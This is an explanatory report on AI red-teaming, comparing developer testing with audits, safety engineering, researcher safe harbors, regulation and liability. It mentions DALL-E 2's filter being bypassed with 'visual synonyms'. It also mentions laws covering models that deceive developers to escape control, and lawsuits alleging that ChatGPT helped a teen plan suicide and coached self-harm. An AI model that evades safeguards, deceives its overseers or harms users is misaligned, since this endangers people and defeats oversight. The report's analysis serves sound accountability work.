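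Emma, an academic whom several companies had hired for red-teaming, told Singh and colleagues that the work improved her expertise. But she also had a university job, and she acknowledged that the arrangement was different for people who needed the income, because the work was temporary and came without employment benefits.

Some testers spend their days looking at violent or sexual material. According to *Organization Matters*, most companies offered them no formal psychological support. One tester said managers gave some guidance in meetings, but "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Images and videos were especially hard to bear. Workers label such material partly to train automated tools that might later spare people from seeing it.

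A woman at an e-commerce company described how managers had gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women. A male colleague who later resigned had said the work affected his sex life, and a manager thought it could harm men's physical health. Managers saw women as more stable and less likely to quit.

This evidence is serious but limited. Only two of the 17 interviewees were women, and the account of the change comes from one of them. The researchers relied on interviews rather than clinical assessments, so the study can't show how many testers suffered lasting harm. It shows that some employers left testers to cope by themselves. Gillespie and colleagues feared this would happen if AI companies repeated the history of content moderation.

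### The testers' defence and the findings that led to changes

Many practitioners thought red-teaming was worth doing despite these problems. Jasmine said it made up for the lack of good ways to evaluate generative models. Paras compared it to a rapid antigen test for COVID-19, which is useful when positive even though a negative result does little to rule out infection.

Most of the practitioners who spoke to Singh and colleagues thought red-teaming worked best shortly before release, after other assessments. Pravin pointed out that by then testers know exactly what the product is for. Philip added that for a model anyone can download, testing at this stage is the developer's last chance to remove a dangerous capability.

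*Organization Matters*, by contrast, attributes much of the resistance from managers to late testing and recommends red-teaming throughout development. A company could do both by running small tests while the design is still easy to change and a full test at the end. For the final test, it would still need someone with the authority to delay the launch.

David thought neither would be enough, because people trying to break a product don't use it the way customers do. A model that draws every nurse as a white woman does less damage if customers never ask it for pictures of nurses. David therefore also wanted researchers to study real users after release.

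In its work on 100 products, Microsoft's red team attacked both the models and the software around them. If Gavin is right that engineers often make their repairs in that software, a team that finds a fault there may give them something they can fix without retraining the model.

The interviews contain few examples of a finding that clearly changed a product. Singh and colleagues describe a promising case from Google DeepMind, where researchers used one language model to attack another. The researchers found that a single offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the target model's training data, and recommended removing it before future training. Removing the joke would be more useful than blocking one bad answer because it deals with the cause, but the recommendation alone doesn't show that the joke was removed.

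An engineer working on a therapy chatbot in China said that psychologists had advised on the product, but users became impatient or anxious when it gave them the long questionnaires that clinics use, so the company shortened them. The company also arranged for a counsellor to see people who showed signs of distress while testing the chatbot. It seems to have learned of these problems by paying attention to users rather than by attacking the chatbot, which supports David's argument for studying how people use these products.

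Another engineer tested an app that let customers try on clothes and make-up virtually. Her team flooded it with commands and tricky questions and tried it on weak network connections. In the first tests, the app fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put the company under a lot of pressure. People there joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

Her team had an advantage over the testers whose boss wanted the defenders to win, because Apple was outside the dispute and could refuse to distribute the app. But most of the tests she described checked whether the app would keep working, so they don't show that Apple would have blocked an app that worked perfectly but gave people harmful advice.

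## How developer-run testing compares with audits and safety engineering

The team that tested the virtual make-up app had help from Apple, an outside company that had written standards and could keep the app out of its store. Few AI red teams have this kind of outside help. Industries such as finance, food and aviation have relied on outside examiners for decades, and several researchers have judged AI developers' practices against theirs.

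### What makes an examination an audit

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 existing kinds of audit, from organic food labels to nursing homes, to draw lessons for AI policy.

*Assessment Choices*, a fact sheet for clients of Sandia, a US national laboratory, recommended an audit for anyone who needed to know whether their systems met a standard, and a red team for anyone with a custom or critical system and "capable or adaptive adversaries". It said a complex system might need both.

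| | Audit | Red-team exercise run by a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A rule or claim that exists before the audit, e.g. the federal standard for organic food | Often the developer's own policy, or whatever the testers consider harmful |
| Independence | Varies from accountants whom the company pays to government inspectors | Employees, or outsiders the developer chooses |
| Access | Premises, staff and confidential records | A chat window or API, and more if the developer agrees |
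| Verdict | The company met the standard or it didn't | A collection of failures |
| Consequences | Recommended repairs, sometimes with penalties or a public report | Whatever the developer decides |

Inspections of American nursing homes are an example of a strong audit. Regulators choose and pay the inspectors, have every home inspected repeatedly, and publish the results. The inspectors visit the building, read clinical records and interview people.

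Inspectors with similar powers over the pharmacy's chatbot could compare its answers with the dose limits on medicine labels, read customers' complaints and ask which employee can switch it off. The twelve testers in the company's own exercise can only chat with it for an afternoon.

All 13 schemes gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Outsiders who examine AI usually have no such right, and Raji and colleagues considered this the most serious weakness in AI auditing.

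### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Many third-party audits are less independent than the name suggests. Ten of the 13 schemes use what accountants call third-party auditors, but in six of those ten, the audited company selects and pays the auditor. Under a stricter definition, the auditors in those six schemes would be second parties.

There is good evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them instead of the firms they audited. Car owners tend to stop using emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, so the stations have a reason to be lenient.

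Enron, an energy company, paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing. Many people think Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies.

Familiarity can also make auditors lenient. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were easier on sites they had inspected before. Changing auditors regularly only partly solves this, because a new auditor has to learn how the company works.

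Similar problems have appeared in audits of hiring software. Pymetrics helped frame its auditors' questions. HireVue's auditor reviewed the documents for one of its assessments but did not independently evaluate its data or models, and anyone wanting to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Raji and colleagues concluded that if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences, the audit may be no different in practice from a self-audit.

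The comparison with red-teaming is imperfect because a company that hires an accountant to audit it usually wants to pass, while a company that hires a red team before launch may want to know what is wrong. Testers may therefore feel little pressure to overlook jailbreaks. The pressure is more likely to affect which subjects they test and what they can say in public, particularly once the company wants to cite the exercise as evidence that its product is safe.

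### Starting with the use instead of the model

Independent testers could still test the wrong things. Khlaaf (2023) made this case in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits. Khlaaf drew on safety engineering, the discipline behind the certification of aircraft and industrial equipment.

Security means protecting a system from outside threats, while safety means preventing the system from harming the world around it. A security red team tests how well an organisation detects and responds to an attack, so Khlaaf preferred to describe prompting models as boundary or stress testing. In Khlaaf's view, calling this work red-teaming implies a rigour that it lacks, and so may give people false confidence.

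Safety engineers first list hazards, or conditions that could lead to harm. They estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and multiply the two to measure its risk. They then decide how much risk is tolerable, add safeguards where a hazard's risk exceeds that level, and check that the safeguards work.

For the pharmacy, one hazard is that the chatbot recommends a dose without knowing the child's weight. Suppose staff rate its severity at 4 out of 4 and its likelihood at 3 out of 5, for a risk score of 12, and have decided to accept a score of no more than 4. They would have to reduce the likelihood to 1. They could make the chatbot ask for the weight and pass the question to a pharmacist if the parent doesn't know the weight. Testers would then have the specific goal of getting a dose out of the chatbot without giving a weight.

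This method depends on knowing what the system is for. Khlaaf borrowed the idea of an "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car is designed to work. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general.

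Khlaaf therefore wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. Assessors would consider the field, the users, the people whose data the system handles, the groups it might treat unfairly, and how harm could reach them. They would also have to consider harm from a system that works as its designers intended. For example, a chatbot could follow the pharmacy's instructions perfectly and still endanger a child if the instructions were bad.

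Khlaaf acknowledged that some of the older methods don't transfer well. Engineers can't yet quantify the failures of machine learning models as they can for industrial control equipment, and a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The pharmacy's 3 out of 5 would therefore be largely a guess.

Deliberate misuse is a further difficulty. Someone may ask a pharmacy's chatbot how to make a poison, even though the pharmacy intended it for questions about painkillers. The developer has to test the model itself for dangers like this, whatever its customers plan to do with it. Khlaaf's approach allows such tests within a wider assessment, but it is most convincing for ordinary harms, which depend heavily on who is asking and why.

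### Questioning the plan

Red teams outside AI also examine decisions made before there is anything to test. Singh and colleagues describe three families of older methods. In alternative analysis, someone builds the strongest case against the prevailing view. Simulations include mock attacks and the "pre-mortem", in which planners assume their plan has failed and work out why. In vulnerability probes, which include prompting a chatbot, testers look for ways to break a real system.

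*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, by Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, argues that AI companies adopted red teaming's probes but neglected its other practices, such as challenging assumptions and considering other points of view. The US military taught officers these practices at Fort Leavenworth after intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq. AI red teams mostly look for flaws in models that engineers have already built.

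The paper proposes red-teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. During maintenance, it would ask what might change after launch. For example, if a manufacturer lowered the recommended dose of a medicine, a pharmacy's chatbot might keep recommending the old dose. Prompting the chatbot before launch would not reveal that nobody was responsible for updating it.

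*Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts*, an older Sandia paper based on five projects, reports that red-teaming is especially useful early, while designers can still readily improve the system.

Majumdar and colleagues argue from history and systems theory, and they present no data showing that broader red-teaming prevents more harm. They concede that methods from computer security may not suit AI. Their description fits some companies better than others, since Microsoft's red team already attacks whole products.

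A wider definition could make the term even vaguer, because a company that had held one pre-mortem could also say it had red-teamed its product. To prevent this, companies would have to say which stages they had examined and how. A wider exercise would also leave the developer in control, because an internal team that opposed building the chatbot would be advising the managers who wanted to build it.

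### What stops outsiders from testing

Outsiders can avoid that problem by testing products after release, but companies' terms of service often forbid it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers and found that many common tests, such as jailbreaks, broke the rules of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others. The rules let companies close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or sue the researcher.

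The researchers knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had documented its "visual plagiarism problem". It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. Lost subscriptions can cost hundreds of dollars.

Fear of suspension can also influence which flaws become public. Some researchers chose milder attacks than they otherwise might have. Many studied Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account. A company's products may therefore have few published flaws because they are good, or because the company deterred researchers from testing them.

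This evidence comes largely from the researchers' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues. They withheld most details of the suspensions to protect people's identities, and they noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. They also heard only from people who had gone ahead with such research, so they may have underestimated how many others were deterred.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, which usually include keeping a flaw confidential for up to 90 days. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would also try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

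The proposal offers two ways to deal with criminals who claim to be researchers. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or companies could review suspensions through an open appeals process. Longpre and colleagues also insisted that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. Even with these safeguards, a company's promise can't protect a researcher from criminal prosecution.

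OpenAI responded first, extending its existing safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, although the researchers found the scope somewhat unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that any organisation can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters must treat good-faith testing as authorised and not take legal action, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

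HackerOne's terms are voluntary, and it is unclear which large AI developers have accepted them. MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* cites a 2025 Stanford report that found companies had been uneven in keeping their 2023 promises on outside testing. Few offered researchers "concrete protections".

Even when researchers have permission to test a model, their reports may not reach everyone who needs them. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so telling only one company leaves the others exposed. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a shared system for reporting flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. As *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* summarises it, researchers would fill in a standard form and a coordination centre would pass it on. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Developers would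 hear about flaws sooner, but they would still decide whether to repair them.

### Developers' own outside testers

Developers can reply that they already invite outsiders to test their models, often with better access than the public has. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* describes changes that followed such testing. Testers found that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI added safeguards and new tests. Others got past DALL-E 2's block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", which are descriptions of things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the block before launch.

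These are the company's own accounts, but they are more specific than most of what interviewees told researchers. OpenAI thanked Feffer and Blili-Hamelin, two of the critics, for advice on the paper.

OpenAI staff usually make the first decisions about what to test, because they know the most about a new model. Outside experts can then add to the list. This is practical, but it means the company's view of the risks influences which experts it invites.

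OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives unusual detail about the terms on which outside assessors test its models. The company offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Some assessors receive models without safeguards or can read a model's written reasoning. All assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

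According to the contract excerpts, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, so an assessor who found a serious flaw before launch would need OpenAI's written permission to warn the public. OpenAI has allowed METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, three organisations that test AI models, to publish detailed reports, but readers can't tell what the confidentiality rule has kept from publication.

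OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, by having outsiders review its method for estimating how dangerous malicious users could make the model. It published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. Readers could therefore judge how OpenAI had responded to the review, even though OpenAI had run the experiments itself.

Government institutes are another answer to the charge that developers control the tests. OpenAI works with the American and British institutes. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic said government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in their models. The institutes don't need developers' money, but under President Trump's June 2026 order American developers still choose whether to give the government access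 to their models. An institute that embarrassed a company could find it harder to get access to that company's next model.

| | Who selects the testers | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless the assessor declines | OpenAI | The assessor, with OpenAI's approval |
| US government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The developer, voluntarily | Depends on the agreement |
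| Researchers using a released product | The researchers | Their employers, funders or themselves | The developer, which can close the account | The researchers |
| Nursing-home inspectors | The regulator | The regulator | The law | The law requires disclosure |

In all three kinds of AI testing, the developer can withhold access. They differ more in publication, and developers have a serious argument for keeping some control over what is published. OpenAI warns of "information hazards", such as a new jailbreak that criminals could copy.

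Other industries protect companies' secrets without letting companies veto the findings. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a summary of the evidence on a new medical device, with the confidential parts removed. NIST has tested face recognition software through an interface that keeps the companies' models private. Raji and colleagues proposed something similar for AI, with a register of all audits, fuller access for regulators and at least a summary for others.

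A tester could, for example, announce that a model had failed a test of whether it would help users make biological weapons, and give the method only to the developer and the government. The developer may know better than the tester which details are dangerous, which is a good reason to give it a few weeks to comment but a weak reason to let it decide whether the public learns of the failure.

### What independence leaves unsolved

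Audits can become theatre too. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing often becomes a ritual in which organisations arrange their work so that auditors can check it, and the checking reassures people whether or not the work has improved. The evidence Raji and colleagues collected gives this worry some support. Very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement, while loose ones let companies shop around for a favourable auditor.

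An independent examiner can also miss a major problem because nobody thought to test for it. For years, NIST tested face recognition software without measuring how well it worked for different groups of people. The agency did not discover until after outside researchers published the study *Gender Shades* that the software could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

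Independent examiners don't always agree either. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more consistent, which suggests that AI auditors would need both.

Companies can also use a good result to distract from other problems. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced legal action over how it had collected people's photographs. The software's accuracy did not affect whether the company had a right to the photographs.

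Raji and colleagues recognised many of these limits. They called their evidence selective and incomplete, and warned against treating "audits" as a magic word. They noted that most audits in other industries work from specific rules, and suggested that AI auditors start with existing law. Asking whether an advertising system breaks the Fair Housing Act is more useful than asking whether it is biased.

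In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observed that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both how an organisation built a system and what the system does, and that few come with evidence that they work in practice. They tested a prototype of their own. Hoda Heidari worked on both this paper and the 2024 survey with Feffer.

Red-teaming remains useful even where good standards exist. If a regulator published 500 prompts that every medical chatbot had to answer safely, developers could train their models on those 500. Red-teamers improvising new prompts could check whether the models were also safe on questions outside the list.

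An audit still requires someone to decide what counts as good enough. Trail of Bits told the US government that, without legal standards, accountability practices could only assess claims that developers had already specified. OpenAI says in its own paper on external red-teaming that the practice needs "externally specified thresholds". An auditor of the pharmacy's chatbot could at least use the dose limits on medicine labels. For a general-purpose model, someone would first have to decide how often it may give a dangerous answer. If the developer decides that, even a fully independent auditor can only check whether the company has met its own target.

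## Whether testing displaced regulation, transparency and liability

Legislatures could set the standards for AI models instead of leaving developers to set their own. The critics' most serious charge against red-teaming is that it makes legislatures less likely to do so, because officials can reassure voters by pointing to a test. In August 2023, Singh and colleagues argued that red-teaming could support accountability only if governments also had "the laws, regulations, and enforcement" to protect people.

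The charge combines three claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming drew attention away from other measures | Officials, researchers or funders moved time and money to testing from work on, say, privacy law |
| Having tested came to count as having met one's duty | A regulator, court or customer accepted a test as sufficient without asking what it found |
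| Stronger rules failed because testing was on offer | Lawmakers dropped a rule, and drafts, letters or testimony show that they did so because companies were already testing |

A shift of attention to testing could be harmless, since an official who watches hackers break chatbots may then write a better bill. Companies could also get too much credit for testing in a year when no legislature was close to passing a law. Only the claim that testing caused rules to fail implies that the public lost a law it would otherwise have had, and that claim is the hardest to prove.

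### The argument for structural rules

The idea that testing can displace regulation came from a debate about audits. In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), the AI Now Institute criticised a package of audits, impact assessments and laws giving researchers access to companies' data. The paper did not discuss red-teaming, but applying its argument to red-teaming is a natural extension.

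The institute's main complaint was that these measures are procedural. They require a company to inspect, document or disclose something, but they don't forbid any result. Under a procedural rule, the pharmacy chain would have to assess its chatbot's advice on children's medicines and publish a summary, and it could comply even if nobody acted on the report. A bright-line rule would instead forbid the chatbot to recommend a dose for anyone under twelve, and an inspector could catch a violation with one conversation.

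The institute expected large companies to absorb procedures as a normal business expense. It also doubted that auditors could agree on what to look for. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, makes companies audit for "systemic risks" to fundamental rights, which leaves auditors a lot of room to choose comfortable subjects. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first firms to audit algorithms, said she would never audit Facebook because its harms were too diffuse for any audit template.

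Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, whom the institute quotes, raised another objection. They argued that work on algorithmic fairness can stop people asking whether a system would be just "even if a system executes its task perfectly". A red team tries to make a system fail, so it misses the same question. If an employer uses software to fire warehouse workers automatically, a red team can find out whether the software fires the wrong people, but not whether software should be firing people.

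The institute concluded that the package "is displacing structural approaches". Its best evidence is testimony to the US House in 2022 by Jordan Crenshaw, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, who called prescriptive regulation "premature" and supported voluntary frameworks like those from NIST. The testimony shows a business lobby offering lawmakers a voluntary measure in place of a rule, which is the mechanism the displacement claim depends on, but it doesn't show that any lawmaker accepted the offer. The institute also wrote that "disproportionate energy" appeared to be going into audits, but it didn't count hearings, grants or staff.

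It did not reject examinations altogether, but preferred inspections by regulators who were checking for a breach of a specific law and could question executives. It cited the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms.

On 10 August 2023, the day before DEF CON's red-teaming event opened, the institute and two other campaign groups announced proposals that applied this thinking to generative AI. In a release that also mentioned the event, Accountable Tech (2023) called the proposals an "antidote to self-regulation", and Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director, said that "voluntary commitments are no substitute for enforceable regulation".

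Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) has three principles. The first is that governments should start by enforcing existing laws, such as those against discrimination and deceptive advertising. The second is that legislatures should then pass simple prohibitions, for example on predictive policing, social scoring and fully automated firing. Legislatures should also stop the dominant cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) from owning large commercial AI products, because rivals depend on them for computing power. The third is that companies should have to prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful.

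Red teams can't test for much of this. For example, prompting a chatbot won't reveal that its maker also controls the data centres that rival companies rent. But the demand that companies prove their systems harmless depends heavily on testing. The groups modelled this demand on drug approval, in which a company runs three phases of trials and about one in ten of the drugs that enter them reaches the market. A drug trial tests one product for one purpose, usually against a comparison group, whereas a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test. Red-teaming that finds no problems can't prove that such a model is harmless.

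The groups accepted that different systems would need different tests, and said they were not necessarily calling for an "FDA for AI". They also wanted yearly assessments with independent auditors who had full access to a company's data, so their framework would probably produce more testing than the White House's approach did. More importantly, and unlike the White House's approach, it would let a regulator block the sale of a product based on the results.

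### What else was in the commitments and the order

Singh and colleagues complained that red-teaming had "pride of place" in the companies' July 2023 promises to the White House, since it came first. A place at the top of a list is thin evidence of displacement, and the list had seven other items. The companies also promised to:

- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model;
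- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated content;
- report what their models could and couldn't do;
- study risks to society;
- build AI for problems such as disease and climate change.

Testing therefore didn't displace transparency in the document. The promises contained no bans, penalties or right to sue, but only Congress, the states or a regulator could have created those.

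The text gives more support to the claim that testing came to count as fulfilling a company's duty, because it set no standard that a model had to pass. A company that red-teamed a model and found fifty ways to get dangerous advice from it had kept its promise to red-team, even if it found no effective fix.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani examined how well the 16 companies that had signed by then kept their promises, scoring each on what it had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

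If red-teaming had displaced the other promises, companies would have neglected the others more. The low score on protecting model weights fits that pattern, but a simpler explanation is that the researchers could score only what companies made public, and companies have good reason not to describe their security measures. The study is better evidence that voluntary promises are hard to check than that one promise displaced another.

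President Biden's October 2023 order also went well beyond testing. It directed the Attorney General to coordinate the enforcement of existing civil rights laws against discrimination involving AI. It called for guidance to landlords who screen tenants with software and to federal contractors who use AI in hiring. Developers of the largest models had to report their red-team results and how they protected the models' weights. To carry out the order, the White House budget office issued guidance that gave federal agencies until December 2024 to adopt safeguards for AI that affected people's rights, or stop using it unless they had a waiver or an extension.

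That last measure is close to what AI Now had asked for, because it attached a consequence to failure. The order therefore shows that officials did not simply choose red-teaming over civil rights. It is still open to the narrower criticism that it dealt with discrimination mainly through the agencies, landlords and employers who used AI, and left it out of developers' interim reports, although developers were best able to change the models.

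According to EPIC, former President Obama put the Zero Trust framework, one of the structural proposals, on a public reading list days after Biden signed the order. This is some evidence against the claim that red-teaming had drawn attention away from other ideas, though one reading list is little evidence of what legislators were doing.

### Laws that combine testing with other duties

Later laws are a better test of displacement, since legislatures can create penalties. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December, cover developers of the largest models. Here they are beside the measures of 2023:

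| | Testing | Other duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Internal and external red-teaming | Seven other promises, with no penalties | Voluntary, until regulation covers the same issues |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Report red-team results to the government | Reports on security; civil rights guidance; limits on agencies' own use | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Carry out and document adversarial testing | Reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model; fines | Duties began August 2025, powers to fine August 2026 |
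| California SB 53, 2025 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, including outsiders' part in them | Report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Publish a safety framework, much as in California | Report incidents within 72 hours; a new state oversight office; fines | Due to take effect January 2027 |

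The three laws are strong evidence that legislatures can require testing alongside other measures. The EU's act is the clearest case because it requires adversarial testing and also bans some uses of AI outright. The bans cover social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and some predictive policing, all of which were on the Zero Trust framework's list in some form.

The campaigners did not treat the measures as alternatives either. In June 2025 Accountable Tech praised the New York Senate for passing the RAISE Act and urged Governor Hochul to sign it, although the bill relied heavily on developers' own safety plans.

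A law can impose several duties and still let testing take the place of a rule. SB 53 doesn't specify which test results are too dangerous. Instead, the developer writes a framework saying how it will judge catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. This is a real improvement on 2023, when companies could break such promises without being fined. But a company could still comply with the law by writing an undemanding framework and following it. Similarly, judges at the public event compared a model with its own model card.

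The reporting duties also have gaps. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a company's model broke into someone else's computers but hurt nobody, the company could argue that it did not have to report the incident.

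Both state laws focus mainly on catastrophe rather than discrimination, so the accountability researchers' complaint about narrow testing applies to them too. Legislators added transparency and penalties to testing, but mostly for the risks developers were already testing for.

### What would have happened without testing

To show that testing stopped a stronger rule, someone would have to identify the rule and when it failed. California's SB 1047 is a good candidate. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire independent auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue a developer that had not taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

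Newsom's public explanation for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't support the displacement claim. If the claim were right, one would expect him to have said that companies were already testing. He instead objected in his veto message that the bill singled out large, expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also warned of "a false sense of security", much as the critics of red-teaming had. His stated reasons may not be the real ones, though, and companies lobbied hard against the bill.

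New York's case fits the claim slightly better. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Hochul and legislators later agreed on followed California's approach of requiring published frameworks and incident reports. This replaced a rule about outcomes with rules about procedure, as AI Now had predicted. But to connect the change with red-teaming, a researcher would need letters or drafts showing that the existence of safety tests persuaded the governor. Industry opposition or a wish to match California's law could also explain it.

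President Trump's rescission of Biden's order looks at first like a natural experiment. If the federal testing duty had been holding back stronger rules, removing it should have made them more likely. No stronger rules followed, and Trump's June 2026 order was voluntary.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rescission changed more than one thing. The president who removed the testing duty also opposed new rules on AI, so Congress was unlikely to pass any, with or without testing. Companies also continued to test and to publish system cards, so members of Congress could still say that the industry was already checking its models.

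Laws that combine testing with other duties don't show whether testing displaced stronger measures either. Suppose a city requires smoke alarms in every flat but sprinklers only in tall buildings. Councillors may have felt comfortable leaving sprinklers out of small buildings because the alarms were required, or they may never have had the votes to require more sprinklers. The law would read the same in both cases, so only the councillors' negotiations would show which explanation was right.

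Researchers could compare similar bills considered in the same year by legislatures with and without an established testing programme to point to, and see which survived. But few legislatures have seriously considered rules for the largest models, and those that have were watching one another. Researchers would probably learn more from interviews with legislative staff or from companies' lobbying letters.

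Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies' announcements reassure the public. The announcements could also reassure legislators, and so displace a law without anyone intending it. But the two researchers studied what companies said and did not examine how legislators responded.

AI Now's position had changed little by late 2026. That September, its co-executive director, Amba Kak, called for oversight that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job", according to the institute's press page. Her remark accurately implies that the voluntary federal arrangement depends on the industry's permission, but it doesn't explain how that arrangement came about.

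### How a test record can help or hurt in court

People harmed by AI systems can sue under ordinary law without waiting for a new statute, and a record of testing can help either side.

In a negligence case, the person suing has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes explain this with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its pier. A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

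*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has a million conversations a year. Tests suggest that one in 200,000 will lead to a child's poisoning, with an average loss of $1 million. The expected loss is five poisonings, or $5 million a year. Sending every question about a child's dose to a pharmacist would cost $800,000. A company that saw these figures and launched anyway would be in serious legal trouble. If the tests had suggested one poisoning in two million conversations, the expected loss would be $500,000, and the company could use the test results to defend its decision.

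Red-team results rarely supply *P*, the probability of harm, because how often skilled attackers succeed isn't how often the system fails for customers. The lawyers would therefore argue about what the transcripts imply, with the company calling the attacks far-fetched and the family saying that one tester had found the flaw in an afternoon.

A company can't escape liability by refusing to test, since courts ask what a reasonable company would have known. But a family can prove what a company knew much more easily if an employee wrote it down. American courts generally don't let people use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, but this rule doesn't protect a test report written before the accident.

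The Ford Pinto is the best-known example. Ford's own crash tests were among the most damaging evidence against it in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* Jurors heard that the tests had shown a rear collision could rupture the car's fuel tank, and that improvements would have cost a few dollars per car. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish conduct worse than carelessness. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeal court upheld the lower sum in 1981.

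The main AI case on this point is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o, the model he used, into one week to launch it before a Google event. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm, but no one intervened.

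The parents cite the allegedly rushed week of testing to argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and the flagged messages to argue that it knew about the danger. OpenAI denies that it caused their son's death. It says that he broke the terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Whatever a court decides, the lawsuit shows that testing a model does not stop people from suing over it.

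The parents also claim that the chatbot is a defective product. In California a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, so evidence of careful testing would help OpenAI less against that claim. But judges first have to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product.

States have made similar allegations about internal warnings. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of hiding serious risks and "suppressing internal safety warnings" while it marketed ChatGPT, including to children. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The states allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people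 to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

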